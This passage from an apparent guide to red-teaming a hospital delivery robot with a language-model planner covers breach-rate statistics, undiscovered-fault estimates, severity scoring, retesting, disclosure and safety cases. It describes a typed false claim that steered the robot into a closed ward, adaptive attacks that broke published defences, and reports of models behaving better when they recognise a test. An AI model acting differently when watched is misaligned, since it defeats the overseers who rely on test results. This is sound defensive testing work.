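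If some attempts succeed, testers report a range for the breach rate. For 3 breaches in 50 attempts, the measured rate is 6% and the 95% confidence interval is about 1.3% to 16.5%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, only 2.5% of 50-attempt tests would produce 3 or more breaches, and if it were at the upper limit, only 2.5% would produce 3 or fewer.

The hospital's pass criterion is also easier to meet than it sounds. A robot with a true breach rate of 1% would get through 50 attempts without a breach about 60% of the time.

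All these rates are per attempt, and an attacker can try again. If the true rate were 5.8%, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have a 70% chance of at least one breach. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% over 392 attempts.

A paper comparing its own attack on a chatbot with an older one reported success rates of 89% for the new attack and 31% for the older one. The 89% came from generating 392 responses to each request and judging the most promising one, while the 31% came from generating only one response to each request. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two percentages measure different things and can't show which attack is better. In a separate test, they repeated unaltered harmful requests 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once.

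The hospital's results could mislead in the same way. If 3 of the 50 attempts end in a breach, each using a different one of the ten variations, then only 6% of attempts succeeded, but 30% of the variations produced a breach.

An inaccurate judge distorts the rate as well. If a share α of attempts truly succeeds, and an automatic judge flags a share *a* of the successes and a share *b* of the failures, the expected reported rate is

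*a*α + *b*(1 − α)

If the true rate is 2%, a judge that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 3% of harmless runs would report about 4.7%. More attempts would narrow the range around the wrong number. The judge's errors can also differ between systems. In an example from the same paper, two systems each have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the reported rates are 60% and 46%. The hospital avoids most of this problem by measuring the robot's position directly.

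### Pooled and repeated attempts

If all 600 attempts fail, combining them gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the average breach rate over the 12 attack goals. Eleven goals could have a breach rate of zero and the twelfth a rate of 5.8%, and the average would still be under 0.5%. An attacker doesn't choose a goal at random, so the hospital needs the bound for the weakest goal.

Even 12 separate bounds are slightly too optimistic when people read them together. Each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 46%. To have 95% confidence in all 12 at once, the hospital can divide the 5% by 12, which raises the bound for a goal with no breaches from 5.8% to 10.4%.

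Repeating near-identical attempts can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. For each goal, the testers run ten variations five times each. If the wording and the scene fully determine the outcome, the last four runs of each variation add nothing, and the hospital has ten pieces of evidence instead of 50. The upper bound is then 26%. The correct bound probably lies between 5.8% and 26%, but the testers can't tell where from a clean result, because they have no breaches to examine for a pattern.

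If the hospital mainly wanted a tighter upper bound on the breach rate, testing 50 different variations would be more useful than the repeats. Even if none of them caused a breach, an attacker could still succeed with another variation.

### Turning a biased search into a probability

A failure search produces more failures than ordinary use would, so its raw failure rate is far higher than the rate in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for this. As Corso and colleagues explain, the search draws situations from a distribution *q* in which failures are common, then weights each failure by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the natural probability of situation *x* and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the search chooses it. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of all failing runs, divided by the total number of runs.

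Suppose three beds stand side by side across a corridor in one of every 1,000 ordinary deliveries, and the search puts them there in half of its runs. In 1,000 simulated runs, the robot gets stuck at the fire door 100 times, always with the beds in place. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002

The robot would therefore get stuck in about one in 5,000 ordinary deliveries, even though it got stuck in one in ten simulated runs. The testers would have needed about 500,000 runs to see 100 such failures if they had not steered the search toward them.

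If the search never tries a wet floor, the estimate leaves out failures on wet floors. Situations that the search rarely tries can make the estimate unstable. Suppose one more failure occurs in a situation that arises in 5% of deliveries but in only 0.5% of the search's runs. That failure has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate from 0.0002 to 0.0102.

Testers can limit the weights by drawing some runs from the natural distribution of conditions. If one run in ten is drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses this technique in a method for deciding when to stop testing.

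Long runs are harder because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. Over 100 steps, a constant ratio of 1.1 gives a weight of about 13,800, while a constant ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.00003. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, report that existing methods don't scale to systems that make many decisions in sequence. Their method learns which disturbances to favour in each state. On four test systems, it gave more accurate estimates than plain random sampling and earlier weighted methods.

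This method doesn't work for a deliberate attacker, because there is no natural distribution to put in the numerator. Once a visitor has decided to push three beds across the corridor, the probability of that arrangement rises from 0.001 to 1. The robot got stuck in 100 of about 500 runs with the beds in place, so the visitor has about a 20% chance of getting it stuck, a thousand times the estimate for ordinary deliveries. Li and colleagues allow testers to sample from a different distribution than the one in real use only if the ratio between the two is known and bounded, and nobody can supply that ratio for an attacker's intentions.

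The hospital can use weighted sampling to estimate how often accidents happen. For attacks, it should report how often they succeed once the attacker has set up the situation, and how much effort the set-up takes.

### Estimating what testers have not yet found

A breach rate describes only the attacks the testers tried. The hospital also wants to know how likely more testing is to reveal a new kind of failure. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, in which software feeds large numbers of generated inputs to a program. Each test corresponds to an insect, and each kind of behaviour to a species.

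The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, counts only the kinds of successful attack that testers have seen exactly once. If there are *f*₁ of these after *n* attempts, the probability that the next attempt reveals a new kind is about *f*₁/*n*. If any one of the *n* attempts had come last, it would have revealed a new kind only if no other attempt had revealed the same kind, which is true of *f*₁ of them.

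Suppose 9 kinds of failure occur exactly once each in the hospital's 600 attempts. The estimated chance that the next attempt produces a new kind of failure is then 9/600 = 1.5%. We can't tell from this estimate how many kinds remain unseen or how serious they are. A hundred very rare kinds can give the same 1.5% as one less rare kind.

The estimate can also be far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the same statistics for a different purpose, quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any true distribution. By that formula, the error after 600 attempts is at most about 21 percentage points with 95% confidence, and the hospital would need more than 250,000 attempts to lower that limit to one point. Real errors are usually smaller than this worst case. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) tried the estimate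 on invented populations of bugs, and it met or exceeded the true value at every sample size. But such a test samples at random from a chosen population, which is much tidier than an attack on a robot.

Böhme explains the assumptions behind the estimate, and the hospital's test strains all of them:

- The attempts have to be independent draws from one unchanging distribution. A robot that remembers earlier requests breaks this assumption, so the testers must restore the same starting state before every attempt.
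- The test oracle has to recognise every failure. If it checks only SR1 to SR4, the estimate leaves out spoiled blood samples.
- The testers' method has to be able to produce the failure. Böhme's example is a fault in a phone app that appears only when the battery is low, which a tool that can't simulate a low battery will never find.
- The testers must not steer later attempts by the results of earlier ones.

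The hospital's repeated attempts violate the first assumption. If a variation causes the same failure every time, that failure appears five times and never counts as a kind seen once. The testers can correct for this by counting variations instead of attempts. If 6 more kinds each occurred several times but in only one variation, then 15 kinds each appeared in only one of the 120 variations. The chance that a new variation reveals a new kind is then about 12.5%, compared with the 1.5% chance per attempt estimated by counting attempts.

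Research on the fourth assumption has changed since the 2018 study in *STADS*, which found that the estimates worked reasonably well even for a fuzzer that learned from its results. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that ordinary estimates for such tools are systematically and substantially too low. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the tool learns, so an engineer who trusts the estimate may stop a test that should have run orders of magnitude longer. The hospital should therefore apply the estimate only to the counted attempts, not to the half days in which testers develop their attacks.

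The estimate can also err in the other direction when one run reveals several new kinds at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which a single run raises the number of kinds seen once from 4 to 1,021. After 100 runs, the estimated probability is 10.21, which is impossible. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such kind, which gives an estimate of 0.03. If the hospital's 9 kinds occurred in only 6 attempts, the corrected estimate would be 1%.

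A more basic objection is that kinds of failure are hard to define. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that such statistics don't work for fuzzing, because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause and because the results aren't independent. In the hospital, a bogus pick-up at the fire door of ward 2 and another at ward 4 could be one kind of failure or two, and the number of kinds seen only once depends on the answer. The testers can reduce disputes by writing a rule before they start. One practical definition here, suggested by Li and colleagues, is that a failure is new if the repairs for earlier failures would not prevent it.

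Their main contribution is a bound that stays valid when testers check it after every attempt and stop as soon as they like the result. With an ordinary bound, stopping this way makes the system look safer than it is. The method works like a bet that the chance of a new failure is below some threshold. In a simple version with a threshold of 10%, the stake starts at 1. Each attempt without a new failure multiplies the stake by 1.1, and each new failure multiplies it by 0.1. The testers may stop once the stake reaches 20, which takes 32 attempts if nothing new appears. A single new failure adds about 25 attempts.

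The full method took much longer on real data. When Li and colleagues applied it to about 5,000 sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds, it needed an average of 3,045 sessions before the bound fell below 10%. A delivery robot probably fails in fewer ways, but the comparison suggests that 600 attempts can't support strong claims about undiscovered failures. The method also requires tests that represent real use, so it suits a random sample of ordinary ward requests better than attacks picked by the testers.

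### Barriers that fail together

When testers can't make enough attempts to show that a breach is rare, engineers may try to calculate a low breach rate from the failure rates of the individual barriers. Suppose an attack makes the task planner produce an unsafe plan in 20% of attempts, and the plan checker missed 5% of unsafe plans in an earlier test. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated breach rate of 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%.

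The earlier test used ordinary unsafe plans, but an attacker can look for requests that lead to plans the checker handles badly. If the checker misses 60% of those, the rate of unsafe plans getting past it is 0.20 × 0.60 = 12%. The second number must be the miss rate on the unsafe plans that this attack produces. A general miss rate is correct only if plans the checker misses are no more common under attack than in the earlier test.

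Barriers can also fail together without an attack. The hospital robot's task planner and plan checker share a world model, so one closure missing from that model can cause both to fail. If they fail on the same 5% of deliveries, their combined failure rate is 5%, not the 0.25% obtained by multiplying their individual rates.

Traditional safety engineering uses several different layers of protection so that no single component needs to be trusted very much. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019), which examined an experimental self-driving vehicle, described it as an open problem whether this was practicable for systems based on machine learning. The question also applies to planners built on large language models, which came after the paper. A second language model that checks the planner's plans may be misled by the same wording, whereas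 a checker with fixed rules and its own signed list of closures shares fewer weaknesses with the planner.

Dependence sometimes makes the true rate lower than the product of the two rates, because the planner rarely produces the plans that the checker misses. The hospital can measure the true rate by attacking the whole chain and counting the attempts that get through both barriers. If the true rate is 12%, the chance of no breach in 50 attempts is only about 0.2%, so a short test would almost certainly show that the calculated 1% is wrong. Supporting the 1% directly would take 299 attempts without a breach.

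### Adaptive attackers and models that recognise tests

All these calculations apply only to the attack method the testers used, and real attackers can change theirs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the original studies had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

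Attackers in the study had ample computing power because the aim was to find out whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Also, none of the 12 defences was a complete robot with a plan checker and a safety controller. The 90% therefore doesn't predict what would happen at the hospital, but it shows why more attempts from a fixed list of attacks aren't enough. They would lower the upper bound without making the result more relevant to an attacker who now uses different attacks.

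The model under test can also behave differently because it is being tested. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside evaluators reported that some language models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that some behaved better when they did. Most of this evidence comes from chatbots and software agents, so it is uncertain how much it matters for a planner that arranges deliveries. The hospital's test does contain clues that it is a test, such as invented patient names, a ward with no other traffic, and ten requests in a row about the same closure.

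If the planner behaves better when it is being tested, failed attacks are weaker evidence of safety, but successful attacks still reveal a weakness. Testers can look for this effect by running the same attack in two forms, one that is obviously a test and one hidden among copies of real requests. If the planner produces a harmful plan in 4 of 50 obvious tests and 15 of 50 disguised ones, the hospital should rely on the second figure and suspect that even this is too low. Equal figures would be harder to interpret, because the planner might have recognised both forms or neither. As with hidden triggers, good behaviour in every test doesn't rule out bad behaviour outside testing.

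Feeding harmful plans directly to the rule-based plan checker remains useful even if the language model recognises every test, because the checker can't behave differently when it is being tested.

### The objection that red-teaming only reassures

Critics argue that red-teaming can make people feel safe without measuring safety. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on language models, most of them run by the companies that had built the models. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half of the published accounts gave specific examples of the problems. Crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to return to risks where harmful output was easy to produce, so they may not have tried harder attacks. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red-teaming as a cure for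 every risk verges on "security theater".

These past cases don't show how companies treat test results today. No release was blocked, but that may be because repairs were enough. Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether they were, because the companies published so little about them. Feffer and colleagues also found that every exercise had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This supports red-teaming as a way to find faults, but it doesn't show that few faults remain.

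The problem of deciding when to stop testing also predates chatbots. Böhme describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helped to certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

Later work has answered parts of the objection. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges the doubts and recommends imitating real attacks on complete products instead of testing models alone. Majumdar and colleagues defend red-teaming as a small part of a larger set of tools. Testing complete products makes the findings more realistic, but even a hundred exercises can't show how much the testers missed in each one.

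For the exercise to count as a measurement, the hospital first needs to state how much effort went into it. Feffer and colleagues propose that reports give the time, money, computing and expertise used, and name the important areas that nobody probed. The effort figures let a reader tell whether "no breach found" followed an afternoon's work or 40 days. The hospital's unprobed areas would include attacks that combine several routes and the training of the main language model.

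Planting known faults helps estimate how many real faults the testers missed. Before the exercise, an engineer who isn't on the team secretly adds faults to the spare robot, such as a staff account with a default password or a missing rule in the plan checker. If the testers find 8 of 10, their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% range of about 44% to 97%. If they also find 24 real faults, the estimated total of real faults is 24/0.8 = 30, so about 6 remain, though the range allows for anywhere from 1 to 30. This estimate assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, and engineers will probably plant the kinds of faults they already know. The 2 missed faults may be more useful than the percentage, because the testers can work out why they missed them. The engineer removes all ten planted faults afterwards, and they don't count against the robot.

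Independent repetition estimates how many faults remain undiscovered without using invented faults. A second team attacks the same version without seeing the first team's results, and the hospital compares the two lists. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all faults, there are 20 in total. Together the teams found 16, so about 4 remain undiscovered.

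The calculation, which ecologists also use to count fish in a lake, assumes independence. According to *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, software faults don't meet that assumption. Both teams will tend to find the easy faults, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of 4 too low. The hospital can reduce this effect by choosing a second team with different skills and tools. If that team finds many faults the first missed, the hospital has good evidence that its testing was incomplete, even if the estimate is imprecise.

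## Recording findings, tracing them to requirements and retesting repairs

The hospital needs every finding recorded in the same form so that it can compare two teams' lists of faults, or the same robot before and after a repair. A note that "the robot can be talked into a closed ward" is of little use six months later if nobody remembers the ward, the language model the robot ran, or the number of attempts it took.

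Public records of robot flaws often lack the details engineers need to reproduce them. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) examined a CVE entry about ROS that gave no details of the system tested, no working attack to confirm the flaw and no basis for rating its severity. They recommend attaching a software container that recreates the tested system, because engineers have to reproduce a flaw before they can repair it. A container can't hold a language model that runs on its supplier's servers, so the hospital's testers also save every plan the model produces. Engineers can then replay the rest of the chain even after the supplier withdraws the model.

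### One complete record

In 3 of 50 attempts, a typed request claiming that ward 2 had reopened led the hospital robot into the closed ward. The record looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | F-01: the robot enters ward 2's linen room while the ward is closed |
| System and model version | Robot software 3.2, plan checker rules 12, map 118, frozen copy of the language model and its standing instructions |
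| Conditions | Simulator connected to a spare set of the robot's computers, quiet corridors, empty cabinet |
| Access level | Full knowledge of the design, use of a ward tablet only |
| Route of influence | Instructions |
| Steps to reproduce | Restricted file R-01 (wording, scene, random seeds) |
| Attempts and successes | 3 breaches in 50, all from variation 7, which ran five times; 2 breaches in 5 replays on the real robot |
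| Requirement breached | SR1 |
| Barriers | The plan checker rejected 19 harmful plans and passed 3, because map 118 shows the linen room as corridor. The safety controller detected no obstacle. |
| Physical consequence | The robot stands in an infected ward for 40 seconds, then drives on to ward 4 |
| Severity | Hazard rating 6 out of 9, CVSS 4.0, RVSS 6.7 |
| Owner | The hospital's map manager |
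| Repair | Mark the linen room as part of ward 2 |
| Retest result | Failed with map 119, passed with map 120 |

The 95% interval for this result, 1.3% to 16.5%, assumes that a breach was equally likely in each of the 50 attempts. If that were true, all three breaches would come from the same variation in only about 1 in 200 such tests. All three came from variation 7, in which the robot had to collect linen, and the map was wrong about the linen room. Recording only the total would have left out the best clue to the cause.

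The owner is one named person, because a finding that belongs to a whole department tends to stay open.

### Three severity ratings

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Version 3.0 has no term for physical harm, so Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018) adapted it for robots as the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*.

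For a flaw whose effects stay within the system that contains it, CVSS 3.0 adds two numbers, caps the sum at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place:

exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. If all three are 0, the whole score is 0.

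For F-01, the attacker types at a tablet (0.55) and needs no special technique (0.77), login (0.85) or help from anyone else (0.85). These values give an exploitability score of 2.52. The attacker can influence the robot's plan but not dictate it, so integrity damage is low and the impact score is 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41. The sum of the two scores rounds up to 4.0, the lowest medium score.

RVSS multiplies exploitability by a factor for the flaw's age, which is 1 for a new flaw, and adds 1.2 × *H* inside the square brackets. *H* is 0.35 if people could get hurt and 0.15 if only the surroundings could be damaged. With *H* at 0.35, the impact of F-01 becomes 6.42 × (0.22 + 0.42) = 4.11 and its score becomes 6.7, which is still medium.

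Another analyst might rate the integrity damage as high, which would give scores of 6.2 under CVSS and 8.9 under RVSS. For this reason, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification of CVSS 4.0, requires every published score to include its vector, a string of letters that records each choice.

Neither score reflects how often the attack worked. The CVSS 4.0 specification excludes the number of attempts from attack complexity. A separate field covers attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control, but it has only two values, so an attack that works once in 50 attempts can score the same as one that works every other time. When users adjust a version 4.0 score for their own site, they can raise it if the flaw could predictably cause major injuries or death, but the base score in a public advisory does not account for human safety.

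The hospital's third rating multiplies severity by exposure. Severity uses the same scale that was used to choose the attack goals, plus a score of 0 for findings that cause no physical harm. Exposure is 3 if the dangerous situation arises every day or the attacker can create it, 2 if it arises about once a month, and 1 if it is rarer. A visitor can't close a ward but can wait for a closure, which happens about once a month, so F-01 has an exposure of 2 and a rating of 3 × 2 = 6.

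The three ratings can disagree badly:

| Finding | CVSS 3.0 | RVSS | Severity × exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-01: a request leads the robot into a closed ward | 4.0 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Anyone on the network can read scrambled staff passwords | 8.2 | 8.2 | 0 |
| Beds trap the robot at a fire door | 2.4 | 7.0 | 9 |

The password flaw is a real one, listed in CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, as one of five flaws in the server that controls a hospital delivery robot. The flaw's vector lists the main damage under integrity, which is odd for a flaw that lets people read data. The vector is also identical to that of the flaw listed before it. If the main damage were to confidentiality and integrity were unaffected, the score would be 7.5. The security flaw is serious either way, but reading a password does not itself move the robot.

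Trapping the robot exploits no software flaw, so many analysts would not give the finding a CVSS score. The score of 2.4 is based on a small loss of availability and an attacker who has to be physically present. RVSS raises the score to 7.0, partly because it accounts for robots in public places, but the finding still ranks below the passwords.

The safety term in RVSS also has little effect near the top of the scale. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues give 10.0 to a telepresence robot that they say poses little danger. They give the same score to industrial arms whose safety functions an attacker could disable. Because of the age factor, F-01's score would rise from 6.7 to 7.9 if nobody repaired it for more than three years, although the robot would be no more dangerous to a patient. That increase may put useful pressure on manufacturers, but it makes the score a worse measure of harm.

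The hospital uses its own rating to decide which repairs come first, and CVSS when it writes to manufacturers and public databases. Even with a hazard rating of 0, the password finding is a step towards a breach of SR1 if an intruder could unscramble a password and use it to delete a ward closure. In that case, the testers add the finding to the attack tree, and it gets the same repair deadline as the worst breach it could lead to.

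### Tracing in both directions

The hospital must be able to start from a requirement and find every attack on it, and to start from a finding and get back to the requirement. For SR1, the trace looks like this:

| Route of influence | Status | Breaches | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tested | 3 in 50 | F-01 |
| Objects and signs | Tested | 0 in 50 | None |
| Sensor signals | Untested: below the budget cut | n/a | n/a |
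| Stored maps, goals and settings | Tested with the closure already deleted | 45 in 50 | F-02 |
| Software and messages | Merged with the deleted closure | n/a | See F-02 |
| Learned model and training data | Deferred: no access to the language model's training | n/a | n/a |

In the other direction, the record links F-01 to SR1, and SR1 to the hazard of a robot inside a closed zone. It also links F-01 to the language model, the map and the plan checker. When the manufacturer updates the checker, the hospital can look up every result that depended on the old one.

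Testers need to record the 50 failed attempts with moved trolleys in as much detail as the breaches. They note each scene, how close the robot came to the ward, what stopped it, and how many hours they spent. Without these records, nobody can calculate a breach rate. The failed attacks are also worth rerunning after an update, since an attack that failed on the old version may work on the new one.

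For each of the 12 cells that the testers didn't attack, the hospital records the reason, because that reason may stop being true. For example, the testers struck out the cell for speeding by instruction because the task planner's actions don't set the robot's speed. If an update adds a "hurry" action for urgent samples, that cell needs testing.

### Findings that breach no requirement

Suppose a forged stop command halts the robot in the doorway of a lift that the hospital uses to bring emergency patients to the operating theatre. The lift can't leave, but the robot has broken none of the four requirements, because it obeyed SR3 and isn't near a fire door.

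Such a finding shows that the list of hazards was incomplete. Closing it as out of scope, or filing it under SR4 because a lift is a bit like an escape route, would hide that gap. Testers instead return the finding to the people who did the hazard analysis. They add the hazard, look for other ways the robot could hold up a lift, and write a new requirement, SR5, that the robot must never keep a lift door from closing for more than 20 seconds. SR5 adds six cells to the table, one for each route of influence.

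The testers can get some information about SR5 from the earlier 600 attempts with little extra work. They saved the robot's true position throughout each run, so they can apply the new rule to the old recordings. Any breach they find counts as a finding. Finding none would be only weak evidence that the robot withstands deliberate attacks, because nobody was trying to block a lift in those attempts.

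The password leak also breaches none of the robot's safety requirements, but the hospital's data protection rules cover it. The trace should point to those rules, with no need to invent a physical hazard that would link the finding to a safety requirement.

### Retesting a repair

A finding stays open until someone who didn't make the repair has tested it. A manufacturer's announcement isn't enough to close it. For example, SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* reported a cloud repair but no publicly verified firmware fix.

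For F-01, the retest has four steps:

1. Run variation 7 on the unrepaired version again. If it no longer works, something else in the test has changed, and a clean result after the repair would mean nothing.
2. Run variation 7 on the repaired version 20 times.
3. Give testers who know about the repair half a day to find a way round it, then make 50 counted attempts with new variations. They also compare every room on the map with the building's floor plans, since an error in one room suggests that there may be others.
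4. Repeat the 100 ordinary deliveries, of which the robot must complete at least 95.

Repeating the original mix of 50 attempts instead would give weak evidence. If three breaches fell at random among 100 attempts, all three would land in the first 50 about 12% of the time, so finding none in the second 50 could easily be luck. Retesting variation 7 compares 3 breaches in 5 runs before the repair with none in 20 after it. If three breaches fell at random among 25 runs, all three would land in the first five only 0.4% of the time.

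With map 119, the robot made no breaches in steps 2 and 3 but completed only 91 ordinary deliveries. The map manager had drawn the linen room's boundary too wide, so the plan checker also rejected the corridor outside the room whenever ward 2 was closed. Map 120 corrected the boundary. The testers repeated all the steps because the new boundary could have reopened the gap. This time, the robot completed 97 deliveries without a breach. The record includes both results.

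The repair also affects parts that other attacks depend on, so the testers rerun the attack goals linked to the map. They can run a differential stress test on the versions before and after the repair to look for anything else that got worse.

### When old results lapse

A clean result applies only to the version and building that the testers attacked. But a breach stays open after an update until a retest shows that the attack no longer works.

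| Change | Clean results that lapse | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | All those that depended on its plans | The attacks by typed request, a sample of the others, and ordinary deliveries |
| Standing instructions to the model (the prompt) | The same, because small changes of wording can alter plans | The same |
| Map | Those for SR1 and SR4 in the changed area | Attacks on the closed zones and fire doors there |
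| Sensor | Those for SR2, phantom obstacles and the simulator's accuracy | Those attacks, with new replays on the real robot |
| Site | Nearly all, because the corridors, network and staff differ | The hazard analysis, then the whole plan |

When testers feed harmful plans directly to the plan checker, the results remain valid after a change of language model, because the tests did not use the model. This evidence therefore takes little work to keep up to date.

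The supplier of a hosted model may change it without telling anyone once the agreed test period is over. To detect this, the hospital can send the model the same 20 requests every morning and count how many of the resulting plans differ from the usual ones. If that number rises suddenly, the old test results need checking. The hospital also sets these results to expire after one year, even if nothing changes on the robot, because attackers' tools improve.

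### Disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the manufacturer privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. The policy that Mayoral Vilches and colleagues wrote for their database normally allows 90 days from first contact. They set a deadline because, by their account, most robot manufacturers ignored security flaws.

The Aethon case shows the process working on a robot much like the hospital's. CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs* reports that the security company Cynerio found the five flaws in December and worked with the manufacturer through CISA from January. On 13 April 2022, HC3, the US health department's cybersecurity centre, alerted hospitals in a one-page *ICS Advisory* (2022). CISA's advisory gives the affected versions, the kinds of weakness, what an attacker could do, the severity vectors and the fixed version,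 but no instructions for an attack. According to CISA's advisory, Aethon checked every site to make sure that firewalls were active and the new software was in place.

Those site checks matter because a published repair still has to be installed. TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* makes this point about a critical flaw in Universal Robots' industrial arms, for which the manufacturer had already released a new version. Before publishing details of a flaw that could hurt patients, the hospital asks the manufacturer to confirm that other customers have installed the repair. It also sets a final publication date so that one slow customer can't delay publication indefinitely.

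F-01 is harder to disclose than a flaw in a server. The wrong entry is in only one hospital's map, but every customer's plan checker relies on its map in the same way, and the language model that accepted the false claim may run in many other products. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, notes that existing disclosure arrangements lack precedents for many flaws specific to machine learning, and that coordination is especially hard when a flaw affects several AI systems. The hospital therefore reports all three parts of the finding to the robot's manufacturer and sends the language model's supplier the part about the model.

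The public report on F-01 gives the robot's version, the access level, the 3 breaches in 50 attempts, the requirement, the barrier that failed, the repair and the retest result. The restricted report, which goes to the manufacturer, the safety officer and whoever reviews the safety case, adds the wording of variation 7, the scenes and seeds, the map, and every finding still open. Ward staff need a short notice as soon as the testers confirm the finding, telling them not to send the robot past ward 2 until the map is right.

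The untested cells are the hardest to assign to either the public or the restricted report, because a list of them shows an attacker where nobody has looked. But leaving them out of the public report would make the robot look better tested than it is, and an attacker can easily guess anyway that a hospital with a limited budget didn't test the robot with forged lidar signals. The public report therefore names the untested routes for each requirement, and the restricted report explains what an attack through them would take.

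## Using red-team results in a safety case

The reviewer of the hospital's safety case receives the restricted report, which includes every finding, repair and retest. The reviewer still needs to know which claim about the robot each result supports or undermines. A safety case states each of these links separately, so a reader can dispute one and see what else depends on it.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

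Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram. It has a few basic parts:

- A goal is a claim that can be true or false, such as "the robot does not enter closed zones".
- A strategy explains how the engineers have divided a goal into smaller ones, for example by component.
- A solution is the evidence at the bottom of the diagram, such as a test report.
- Context states the conditions under which a goal applies, such as the building and the software version.

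Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, draw all their arguments this way. They also put black squares, called assurance claim points, where a reader needs a separate reason to trust part of the argument. One is on the list of hazards, because addressing every listed hazard doesn't show that the system is safe if the list is incomplete.

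Failed attacks can be used as a solution supporting a goal about a barrier, provided the context describes the attackers. Successful attacks are defeaters, and searching for them tests the argument as well as the robot. A finding that breaches no requirement, such as the robot stuck in the lift doorway, belongs at the assurance claim point attached to the hazard list.

### What SACE prescribes

SACE, from the University of York, has eight stages, which engineers repeat as the design changes. Each stage produces part of the safety case, built from a ready-made GSN pattern. The guidance covers only work done before the system enters service, and none of its stages deals with attackers. The last column below shows where adversarial testing could fit.

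| Stage | What the engineers do | Where an adversarial test could fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define what the robot does by itself, where, and in which scenarios | Look for situations that people could create and the scenarios omit |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Examine each decision against the true state of the surroundings and the state the robot has recorded | Look for false records that an attacker could cause |
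| 3. Safe operating concept | Write safety requirements for the whole system, and tighter limits for when something fails | Turn the requirements into attack goals |
| 4. Safety requirements | Divide the requirements among components without losing their intent | Look for a hazard that arises while every component meets its own requirement |
| 5. Design | Choose and justify redundancy, fault tolerance and monitoring | Attack several barriers through an input they share |
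| 6. Hazardous failures | Work out how this design could fail, and add protection | Feed components false but believable data |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Show that the robot detects when it has left its intended conditions and then keeps the risk low | Push the robot over the boundary, or hide the boundary from it |
| 8. Verification | Test the system or prove properties of it, and record the results | Attack the finished system and count the breaches |

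Stage 2 needs very little change to include an attacker. In an example with an office robot, Hawkins and colleagues compare whether an object is in the robot's path with whether the robot has detected it, then consider whether the robot continues, slows down, goes round or stops. If the robot doesn't detect an object in its path and continues, it hits the object. The method defines the hazardous scenario by the object and the decision, and treats the robot's false record as a possible cause. A ward that is closed but marked open in the world model fits the same form, whether the cause is a software fault or an intruder.

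Stage 5 is weaker against attack. Under SACE, a runtime monitor should be independent of the components it monitors but may take the same inputs. The hospital robot's original plan checker met that description and still missed the deleted closure. Sharing inputs may be acceptable when errors are random and rare, but an attacker who finds the shared input can defeat both the monitor and the component it monitors with one change.

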